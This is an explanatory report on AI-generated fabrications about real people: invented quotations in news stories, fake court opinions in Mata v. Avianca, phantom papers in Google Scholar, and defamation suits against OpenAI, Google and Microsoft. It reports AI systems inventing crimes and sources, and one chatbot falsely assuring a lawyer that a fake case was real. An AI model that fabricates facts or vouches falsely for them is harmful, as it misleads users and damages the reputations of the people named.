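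A spokesperson for the newspaper told Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, that the tool had supplied a link to a video of a speech along with the supposed transcript. Watching the video would have exposed the error. The day after publication, a reader looked through Poilievre's March speeches and asked the reporter on Bluesky where the quotation came from. The correction appeared on 1 May, more than two weeks later. The newspaper said the delay occurred because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. It replaced the quotation with a milder one from an April speech, in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties.

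Of the people misquoted in these cases, only Shambaugh is known to have reported the problem himself. The others relied on a journalist or reader who found the wording odd and checked it. A false quotation can spread until someone checks. A journalist at the news site WinBuzzer credited Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) with words from an article she never wrote, then repeated them in two later stories, according to EFF. He had also credited her colleague Eva Galperin with a quotation that used the same phrase, "get-out-of-jail-free card". The links for both quotations were dead, and he acknowledged that the quotations were bogus.

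Nobody has measured how common invented quotations are in the press. In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) introduces Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes in journalism, which includes the Poilievre quotation. The list can contain only errors that someone has caught, and quotations are much harder to search systematically than references because there is no index of them.

### Court opinions under real judges' names

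Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. An invented opinion should be much easier to expose than an invented remark, because courts index their decisions thoroughly. In a citation such as "925 F.3d 1339", the numbers give the volume and first page of a decision in the *Federal Reporter*, a series that publishes the opinions of US appeals courts. Courts also assign each case a docket number when it begins.

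In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel describes how invented opinions reached a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had always practised in state courts, asked ChatGPT for federal cases that would help and then asked for more. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited and submitted it on 1 March 2023.

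Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the decisions. Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them, and on 25 April they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. These invented opinions were several paragraphs or pages long and carried the names of real judges.

One of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, names Adalberto Jordan as its author and Robin Rosenbaum and Patrick Higginbotham as the other judges on the panel. Jordan and Rosenbaum sit on the appeals court that supposedly issued it, but Higginbotham sits on a different one. The opinion starts with a lawsuit over a man's death, then turns to another man who was refused a seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, carries Judge Reggie Walton's name. It confuses the District of Columbia with the state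 of Washington and cites itself as a precedent. A reader who believed these judges had written the opinions would have reason to doubt the judges' competence.

The opinions also misrepresented other people and institutions. *Miller v. United Airlines* lists a lawyer named Alberto R. Gonzales, the name of a former US attorney general. It also says the airline filed for bankruptcy in 1992, but Castel found no record of a filing around that time. *Varghese* attributes words to a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain them.

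Looking up *Varghese* in the indexes showed that its docket number belonged to another case and its page reference led to a different decision. The appeals court's clerk confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. Schwartz himself had looked for the full opinion and failed to find it, but he said he had assumed that ChatGPT could not make up a case. By his own account, he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real only after the cases were before the court. It answered that the case existed and was available in the main legal databases.

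Castel listed several harms, including "potential harm to the reputation of judges and courts" named in the fake opinions and to parties credited with fictional conduct. He did not find that anyone had thought less of a judge because of the opinions. The case also showed how easily the fakes could spread. Lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally included three of the invented cases in the table of authorities for their own brief, though they soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

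Castel also considered whether the lawyers had committed forgery. US law makes it a crime to forge a federal judge's signature or a federal court's seal. The fake opinions had neither, so he concluded that the lawyers had not broken that law, but he wrote that submitting them raised similar concerns.

Castel called the situation unprecedented in 2023, but chatbot inventions have since appeared in at least one murder appeal. In September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court held a defence lawyer, Stephen Aaron, in contempt over a filing that contained made-up police testimony, according to The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026). Aaron said he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial. Invented testimony resembles an invented quotation, but it is easier to disprove because a lawyer can compare it with the trial record.

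### Telling the people named

In *Mata*, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and gave them 14 days to write to each judge falsely identified as the author of one of six invented opinions. Each letter had to include the sanctions order, a transcript of the hearing and the fake opinion, and the lawyers had to file copies with the court. Castel did not require an apology "because a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

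The order required a letter to Jordan, who had supposedly written *Varghese*, but not to Rosenbaum or Higginbotham, who appeared only as members of the panel. It also did not require one to Gonzales, whose name ChatGPT had used too.

Notifying the person named in a fabrication is a modest remedy, but without it that person may never find out, even if a fine or retraction follows. A judge who receives a letter also has an official document to show anyone who later comes across the fake opinion. Notification takes little work, and this case required only six letters. However, a letter does not remove copies already in circulation, and nobody can send one until someone discovers the fabrication.

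Castel could order the letters because the lawyers were before his court and the federal rules on sanctions allow instructions as well as fines. An editor can contact people who were misquoted without a court order. Fisher apologised to Shambaugh directly, and Bacon spoke to people whom his reporter had misquoted. Anyone who retracts an invented quotation already knows whose name is on it, so writing to that person adds very little work.

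## How non-existent works enter citation databases and get removed

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was reading a manuscript for a journal he edits when he found a reference crediting him with "Education governance and datafication", supposedly published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. He has written for that journal and studies all three subjects in the title, but he never wrote the paper. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching the web for the title and finding another version, dated 2022 and in a different journal, that listed his occasional co-author Nelli Piattoeva as second author, though neither of them had written it.

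Google Scholar had an entry, with 43 citations, for a paper that nobody wrote. The librarian Aaron Tay uses this example in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* to explain how such papers can enter the scholarly record.

### How an index makes an entry without a document

A citation database starts with a collection of documents. Software extracts the reference list from each one, tries to match every reference to a work already in the database, and counts the matches for each work. Matching is the hard part because real references often contain abbreviated journal names, variant spellings and typing errors. Rules that are too strict miss citations to real works, while rules that are too loose may link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and wrongly increase that paper's citation count.

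Databases differ in what they do with a reference that matches nothing.

| Database | Reference with no matching work |
|---|---|
| Google Scholar | May become an entry of its own, with a citation count |
| OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar | Apparently stays hidden and creates no entry |
| Crossref | Stays as a line in the citing paper's record |
| Scopus, Web of Science | Users can search for it, but only through a little-known feature |

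Google Scholar labels these entries "[CITATION]". They have no abstract and usually no link to a text, and their details come only from other papers' reference lists. Tay points out that the entries are useful because the cited work may exist as a printed book or a blog post, and his own blog posts have such entries. He suspects that Google waits until several papers have cited a title before it creates an entry.

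Crossref registers DOIs for scholarly publishers and stores the reference lists they send with their papers. An invented paper has no Crossref record unless somebody registers one, but Crossref still stores the false reference to it. Naddaf and Quill report that Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist who screens references sampled from Crossref, has found more than 500 papers with DOIs that lead nowhere or to the wrong work. OpenAlex used to list only works it could match to a Crossref record, which kept out most titles that existed only in reference lists.

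Researcher profiles are the part of this system the named person is most likely to see. Vasant Dhar and Maryam Farhang both found articles they had not written on their Google Scholar profiles. Profile owners can delete an item from their profile, but the entry stays in search results.

An entry can also spread beyond Google Scholar through library search systems, reference managers and academic social networks. Tay describes publishing platforms that turn each item in a reference list into a link to the reader's own library. A reader who clicks on an invented reference then sees what looks like a catalogue record, with an offer to order the paper from another library.

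### Forty-three citations

Some authors probably copied the Williamson title from other papers. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about a fifth of authors read the works they cite, while the rest probably take references from other people's bibliographies. Some papers citing the title are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the first error may have been human. But Tay notes that these are very poor sources and their dates may be wrong. A paper from 2019 could not have cited either of the versions that Williamson quotes, which are dated 2021 and 2022.

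Language models could also have invented the title repeatedly. The paper summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* examines this reference and finds that its versions combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable patterns. The study drew on 137 citing papers and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. Authors who copy a reference normally copy its details too, so the variety suggests that models made up many of the versions anew. The study also had an AI system write ten essays on the same subject, in which 9.2% of the references were hallucinated and one exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson title. This match is hard to interpret, because a model with web access could have found the reference on a page that already cited it.

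Rolling Stone reported that Andrew Heiss, who teaches public policy at Georgia State University, looked up suspicious references in his students' essays and found dozens of published articles citing slight variations of the same made-up studies. His students were confused about losing marks for citing sources that published papers also cited.

Asking a chatbot whether a paper exists can make things worse. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the Williamson paper, it told him the paper existed and linked to another journal's page, where an article cited the same invented title. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a Bluesky post in which the supposed authors disowned it, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. Newer models may do better. Still, people in Williamson's position have a practical reason to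 deny authorship in public, because search tools can then find the denial.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting, but they do not audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. They estimated that in August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were therefore rejecting many of the worst papers, probably for other faults, but an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references were in manuscripts that moderators accepted.

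The two figures fit together because arXiv rejects relatively few papers. Let r be the number of references in rejected manuscripts for every reference in accepted ones. Then

share that gets through = 1 / (1 + 4.5r)

If both figures describe the same period, a share of 78.8% implies about six references in rejected manuscripts for every hundred in accepted ones (r ≈ 0.06). Most invented references are in papers that give moderators no other reason for suspicion, so stricter moderation of the usual kind would catch few of them.

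Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The sample includes only preprints that journals later published, not manuscripts that editors rejected because of their references, so 85.3% is not the share of all invented references that journals miss. Some unmatched references are also to real works, which authors have no reason to remove, and any left in the calculation would raise the figure. Still, the result shows that peer review and copy-editing seldom correct the reference lists of papers that get published.

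A journal's standing is a limited guide to whether its references are real. In biomedicine, the top tenth of journals by impact had markedly fewer hallucinated references and the bottom tenth had markedly more. Among the rest, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published bibliographies, and then checks those by hand. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI says his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers. He has a financial interest in the tool, but his finding is compatible with the bioRxiv result if editors mostly reject manuscripts with bad citations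 instead of correcting them.

### Why database checks become less reliable

In all four collections they studied, Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Anyone who searches Google Scholar for one of these titles will find an entry and may not check further.

The same problem affects researchers who count invented references. Zhao and colleagues treat a title as real if Google Scholar consistently shows it cited in multiple papers, so "Education governance and datafication" would probably pass. Topaz and colleagues searched Google Scholar and three other databases in their biomedical audit, so an invented title with a "[CITATION]" entry could count as a real work with the wrong identifier. Both methods can therefore miss the invented references that have spread most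 widely.

Zhao and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models on the same open-access papers, so future models may learn the false references in them. Tay thinks this is unlikely for any particular title, because it would make up too little of the training text to have a reliable effect, though he knows of no direct test. The experiment with 26 models described earlier gives his view some support, as the titles those models generated bore little resemblance to fabrications already in print. A title that dozens of papers repeat is more worrying, because models learn repeated facts much better than facts that appear only once. For now, there is better evidence that false references reach models through web search, which requires no retraining. Tay saw ChatGPT rely on a contaminated page in this way.

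### Fake records with real documents

Checking that a document exists does not catch a fake that somebody has uploaded. The 1,655 Zenodo records that Brzozowski and Chung found under stock AI names all have genuine DOIs, and anyone with a free account can create more, as 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* explains. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index such names without verifying them. Some also appear on ResearchGate, in made-up research groups whose members have names typical of different companies' models. OpenAlex's caution about unmatched references does not protect against these records, because each has a file and an identifier.

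Fake documents can also cast suspicion on real researchers by citing their genuine work. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking who had cited her when she found a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that the six listed authors do not exist, although three were listed with the same affiliations as the real team. Many of the references were unrelated to the subject and led to the work of a few researchers, one of whom had a conference paper with 91 citations, nearly all from preprint servers.

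The two researchers who seemed to gain the most deny any involvement. One says he noticed the strange citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked for the preprints to be taken down. The other wrote to SSRN asking it to remove the copy and complaining that his reputation had been harmed. Nobody has established who uploaded the papers. Liebel and Baltes acknowledge that someone could use the same trick to discredit a rival, so a sudden rise in citations is poor evidence against the person cited.

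No one has proved that AI wrote the copies. Liebel was judging from the wording when he said the text read as if someone had asked ChatGPT to rephrase the paper and change nothing else. He traced the originals of 15 fakes on SSRN by searching for technical terms that a model would be unlikely to alter. SSRN had already removed 11 of the fakes for plagiarism when reporters asked about the case, and it then removed the other four.

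### Checking by hand and by machine

Much of the work of proving that a paper does not exist falls to librarians. They have to keep looking until they are confident that nothing is there, whereas a search for a real paper ends when they find it. When Nature's reporters checked suspicious references, they tried the link or DOI, searched the web and then checked the journal's archives. Rolling Stone reports that, by some estimates, librarians spend up to 15% of their working hours on requests for records that chatbots have made up. The article gives no source for this figure, which is a maximum and so gives little indication of how much time librarians typically lose.

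Librarians also find fakes that editors missed. A librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in Sheffield told Retraction Watch that the number of hallucinated references in a Springer Nature paper was "preposterous". The paper's author then sent a replacement list that contained more nonexistent sources, and later sent one with real references.

Software can do some of this work. Shi and colleagues tested several systems on 467 fake and 2,889 genuine references from actual manuscripts.

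| System | Fakes caught, of 467 | Genuine references wrongly flagged, of 2,889 |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 | 1,379 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 | 412 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 | 756 |
| GPTZero | 338 | 1,358 |

The researchers built both CiteAudit and the test. Even the system's low error rate would create a lot of work, because fakes are much rarer in ordinary papers than in this sample. Among 10,000 references with 39 fakes, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, it would flag about 37 of the fakes and more than 500 genuine references. Fakes would make up a somewhat larger share of the flagged references under Shi and colleagues' wider definition, which includes real papers with false authors.

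GPTZero wrongly flagged 47% of the genuine references in the test, but this may not reflect how the company works in practice. When it screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, it flagged 9,000 (1.3%) for people to check. The organisers rejected every manuscript in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not give the number.

Some false alarms come from errors in the databases. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the record in the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive. In 229 cases, the reference printed in the paper was correct and the archive's copy of it was wrong. An editor who trusted the archive could have wrongly accused an author of inventing a reference.

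Academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus avoid most of the problem by controlling how references get into the answer. In one design Tay describes, the database gives every passage a code, and the model cites a passage by writing only its code. Ordinary software then confirms that the code belongs to a document the search retrieved and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never writes an author's name, so it can't invent one. In his own test of 100 references, Tay found that tools of this kind almost never produce fakes. They still repeat mistakes in the index and cite real papers for claims the papers do not support.

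Checking references before publication helps the named person most, because it keeps the false credit from becoming public. But the check protects them only if it compares authors as well as titles, and the citing author may send a rejected manuscript to a journal with looser checks. Williamson learned of the invented paper only because he happened to edit the journal that received a manuscript citing it.

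### Corrections and retractions

Most invented references remain in papers after publication. Maxim Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected. By that figure, publishers had acted on about 45 of the 2,810 papers, although he told CBS News that they had acted on "none". Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) dates the count to February 2026, so publishers had had little time to act on the newest papers.

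A correction helps the named person most when the false reference can be replaced with a real work of theirs. The dental paper that wrongly credited Guillaume Cabanac with a *Nature* article now cites the preprint he actually wrote. If there is no such work, the journal can only delete the reference or cite someone else's work instead.

Researchers disagree about when a journal should act on fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues recommend correction or retraction when the references compromise a paper's conclusions, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Of the papers they flagged, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references, and removing them probably wouldn't change the findings of many of those papers. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, argues that the journal must publish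 a correction even if the findings are unaffected. His rule is better for the person named in a fabricated reference, because the error affects them whether or not the paper's conclusions hold.

Retraction is a judgement on the citing paper. Springer Nature's research-integrity director told Naddaf and Quill that the company corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose and show that the rest is reliable, but that invented references more often reflect wider problems. A retracted paper usually stays online, including its reference list, with a notice attached. People can still cite the paper despite the notice. Williamson notes that "zombie citation" originally meant a reference to a retracted work that authors kept citing.

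Neither remedy necessarily removes the entry in Google Scholar. Forty-three papers from many publishers cited the Williamson title, and each publisher can correct only its own. If Google does require several citations before creating an entry, dozens of papers might have to be corrected before too few citations remained to support it. Topaz and colleagues suggest that indexes attach integrity warnings to the records of papers with fabricated references. Such warnings would help readers of those papers, but a label on the invented title itself would help Williamson more. Tay makes a similar suggestion, that Google Scholar add warnings to its "[CITATION]" entries or show where they came from.

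### Penalties for the citing author

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references. In a post quoted by FlowingData (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that each author "takes full responsibility" for a paper's contents, however the authors produced them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the standard is "incontrovertible evidence" of AI hallucination. An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. After the ban, some authors can submit only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

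Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The standard of proof would also be hard to meet with a false reference alone, because the reference would be the same whether an author copied the Williamson title from Google Scholar or pasted it from a chatbot.

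Universities and funders could impose heavier penalties. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that invented citations can amount to fabricated data in a literature review or a bibliometric study, where the citations are the evidence. They do not extend this to every invented reference. Under their argument, for example, a single fake in the introduction to a chemistry paper would normally be carelessness.

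These penalties may deter future false attributions, but a ban doesn't correct papers that already contain them or inform the people named. A ban could also fall on the wrong person, since arXiv usually holds all listed authors responsible and some submitters list people who never agreed. Sigurðsson says that joint responsibility applies only to those who consented, and that arXiv would generally report to the relevant institution anyone who added an author without their knowledge. He recalls submitters from outside a large research collaboration listing it as an author without telling it.

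## Defamation suits against AI companies in the United States

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court penalised the lawyers who relied on material ChatGPT had invented, not the company that built ChatGPT. A person who wants to hold the developer responsible usually sues for defamation, the publication of a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Someone falsely credited with a respectable paper will seldom have such a claim, because the credit does not harm their reputation. They would have to rely on other areas of law. The existing suits therefore concern false accusations, often accompanied by invented evidence or by real sources that do not support them.

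Plaintiffs had filed nine defamation suits against AI companies in US courts by June 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). Eugene Volokh, the law professor who keeps the count, has written about these cases since the first one.

Each state has its own defamation law, but a plaintiff must generally prove four things:

- a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, of a kind that harms a reputation
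- publication, which means that the statement reached at least one other person
- fault on the defendant's part
- damage, which some states presume when the accusation is serious enough

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether the plaintiff is a public figure. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, the test does not concern ill will. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. A private person can usually win by showing negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and an actual loss.

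How far a suit has progressed also matters. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If they would, the suit moves to discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Of the suits described here, only *Walters v. OpenAI* has reached summary judgment.

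### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a syndicated radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either offence. When Riehl asked for the full text, ChatGPT made up the whole document, including a wrong case number, according to the extract from Walters's claim in The Volokh Conspiracy.

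Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court that June. According to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI argued that Riehl did not and could not understand the statement as defamatory, and that ChatGPT's output was not a publication. Brown and Hummel report in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (2024) that Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. OpenAI won summary judgment in May 2025, after discovery.

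The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, and that Riehl himself had not believed it. The reasonable-reader standard allows "time for reflection", so a first impression is not decisive, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm writes that the court emphasised four facts. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document he asked about, and OpenAI had warned in its terms of use that outputs might be inaccurate. Riehl also had a copy of the real complaint, and he quickly recognised the summary as fabricated.

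The warning in the terms of use applies equally to every answer, so it gives a reader no reason to doubt one answer more than another. ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the document was about this particular answer, and a careful reader would have distrusted any summary that followed. Few people who ask a chatbot about a neighbour or a job applicant will get such a specific warning, and even fewer will have the true record. The ruling gives OpenAI much less protection in those cases than its result might suggest.

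Walters also lost on fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The court said he had no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that Riehl's output would probably be false. Knowing that a product makes mistakes does not amount to knowing about a particular mistake. Otherwise, every developer would act with actual malice whenever its model made a damaging error. But under the court's rule, a public figure can almost never win a suit over the first appearance of an invented accusation, however cruel.

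Walters acknowledged that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. Riehl never published the accusation. When the case began, Volokh predicted that it would be "hard to maintain", although he thought libel claims over AI output were viable in principle.

### Whether readers take the output as fact

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and people often read them without having chosen to use a language model. James Keene sued Google over four of them. In 1997 Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and received a ten-year sentence. He then worked as a prison informant for the FBI and helped gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. The authorities later expunged Keene's conviction, and his memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

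Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim to Go Forward* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling in Keene's case. Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" read that he was serving life without parole for murdering three women, and that a search on whether he was still alive returned a statement that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. The software probably confused Keene, who was an informant, with the man he informed on.

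Each overview supported its claim with a distorted citation, a link to a real Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement.

Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026), a legal news report on its brief. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let most of the case continue. Google maintained that every overview carries a notice that it "may include mistakes", but Keene's lawyer had run test searches and found no such notice. Durkin could not settle that disagreement on a motion to dismiss, so he considered the overviews as if they had no disclaimer.

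Google also pointed out that users could follow the link and see that Wikipedia contradicted the overview. Durkin reasoned instead that a factual statement with a citation gives the impression that the overview is summarising verifiable facts and that the reader need not look further. The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an invented source, which a reader has even less reason to suspect. A Munich court has also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links, as Connor reports for Deutsche Welle.

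*Walters* did not help Google either. Riehl had chosen a chatbot, knew from experience that it could return fiction, and had accepted several warnings. By contrast, Durkin wrote that someone who types a name and "net worth" into Google "is seeking factual information, not AI work product".

If Google later proves that each overview carried a disclaimer, the court will have to decide how much such a short notice changes. It seems unlikely to be a complete defence. A newspaper could not escape liability for a false murder accusation by printing on every page that its stories may contain errors, and Volokh has argued since 2023 that a developer's general warning does not rule out a libel claim. Still, a notice's wording and position affect how people read the answer, so a large warning beside an answer about a named person would help a developer more than a grey line at the foot of the page.

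Some false statements in these cases combine facts that are true of different people. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its search engine, Bing, combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, who had been convicted of a terrorism-related offence. In *Large Libel Models*, a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, Volokh explains that an ordinary search might have shown stories about both men and let the user work out that they were different people. Bing instead joined the two with the word "however" and left out the second man's first name.

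Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and Elon Musk's company X concern alleged exaggeration of a real fraud case. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court ruled against him on the registration claim but left the fraud claims for trial, and he then settled without admitting anything. Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and X's chatbot, Grok, told users that a federal court had found him responsible for deception. According to a blog post on the suits, Grok described the SEC's view correctly but apparently misstated the court's.

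Exaggeration is harder to sue over than invention because an inaccurate statement is not defamatory if its substance is true. This is probably why Keene's case no longer includes one of the four overviews about him. That overview said he had been convicted of drug trafficking, which is close to what he had admitted in 1997.

### Proving that somebody saw it

Unlike a newspaper's accusation, a chatbot's may exist only in one user's chat history, so the person accused has to find out who saw it. This was a central issue in *Starbuck v. Google*.

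Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs its AI products generated from 14 August to 17 October. The outputs described accusations of rape and stalking, a criminal conviction for violating a restraining order, abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, and a guilty plea after he supposedly shot a man in the leg. Some placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made up the claims and the sources it gave for them. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

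In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July to dismiss the suit. She did not find Google liable or Starbuck's allegations true. In Delaware, a case continues if the plaintiff could conceivably win on some reasonable reading of the alleged facts. Adams describes this as a test of possibility, lower than the federal test of plausibility that Keene had to meet in Illinois. She also took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

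Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the outputs. He had mentioned his children and colleagues, two strangers who approached him in 2025, and a much larger number of unknown users. One stranger, a woman, asked him whether the assault allegations were true. The other had read in a Google AI answer that he took part in the Capitol riot, and believed it. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them at this stage, though his lawyer conceded that they would eventually have to give evidence.

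For the larger group of recipients, Starbuck relied on the AI's own output, which he said included an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that Starbuck could not call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then ask the court to trust it on this point. Adams replied that accepting the objection would mean drawing an inference in Google's favour, which the rules forbid on a motion to dismiss. She considered it at least possible that the AI tracks its users, had counted them correctly, and had not been manipulated into the answer. If millions of people had received some falsehood about Starbuck, she could infer that some of them had received the statements he was suing over.

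The figure is poor evidence, whatever its value in a pleading. A language model can make up a seven-digit number just as it makes up a volume number for a paper that does not exist. Unless Google had connected the model to records of other people's conversations, it could not have counted them. But Google may hold records that show who received what, and a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can ask for them. This access to evidence may be the ruling's most valuable result for someone accused in other people's private chats.

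Adams also declined to follow the part of *Walters* that relied on Riehl's disbelief. Under Delaware law, the plaintiff must show that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, but need not show that the reader believed it. Belief still matters, since an accusation that nobody believes is likely to do less damage, but it no longer decides the case at the outset. Adams also left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later, because she did not know their wording, how prominent they were or which users had seen them. Google asked her to accept their contents without evidence, and she refused.

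The readers in Keene's case are easier to identify. Several people can enter the same search, and he alleges that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the first two overviews, so he can ask them to testify. He also says that the statements were "accessible to tens of millions of users daily", but that describes Google's audience and does not show how many people searched for him.

### Notice as evidence of actual malice

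Developers benefit from the *Sullivan* rule because their products generate speech. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh argues that AI output should have as much constitutional protection as the output of the New York Times. Software has no state of mind, so the court must look for knowledge or recklessness among the people who run it. Writing about Starbuck's suit in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh argued that a company's own conduct may amount to actual malice if the company learns that its model is making a false accusation and lets it continue.

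Notifying the company of a false statement can therefore give a plaintiff the evidence that Walters lacked. Starbuck alleges that he notified Google repeatedly. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, linked him to a white supremacist and would argue for Starbuck's execution when asked. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He posted again that month. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent written notices that reached Google's legal department.

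All 22 outputs in the suit came after those two notices, the first five just two days after the second notice. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard's statements, but Adams treats those as background. She still considers them relevant because Google merged Bard into Gemini, which might share Bard's faults.

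Google's two main objections to the notices were that Starbuck had not attached them to his complaint, so nobody could tell which statements they identified, and that they had gone to lawyers rather than to engineers who could change the model. The second objection relies on an established rule that a plaintiff suing an organisation must "bring home" actual malice to the people responsible for the publication. Knowledge elsewhere in the organisation is not enough.

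At a newspaper, the people responsible for a statement are usually a reporter and an editor. Adams found almost no case law on who they would be at a company whose model composes each answer on request. She observed that a team runs such a product, and that the team might include the legal department. She considered it possible that the notices covered the same false claims as the 22 outputs, that they reached the responsible staff, and that those staff could have acted but did not. Starbuck will have to prove each of these points.

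What the notices said could decide the outcome. If they complained only about false accusations of sexual assault, they gave Google good reason to expect more of the same, but hardly any reason to expect a story two months later about a shooting with a 9mm handgun. Starbuck could reply that the notices concerned the model's general tendency to invent crimes for him, and that Google should have stopped it from discussing him until it was fixed. If a court accepted this, one notice could cover accusations that the model had not yet invented. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority that required him to do so in his legal complaint, and what developers should do after receiving notice remains an open question.

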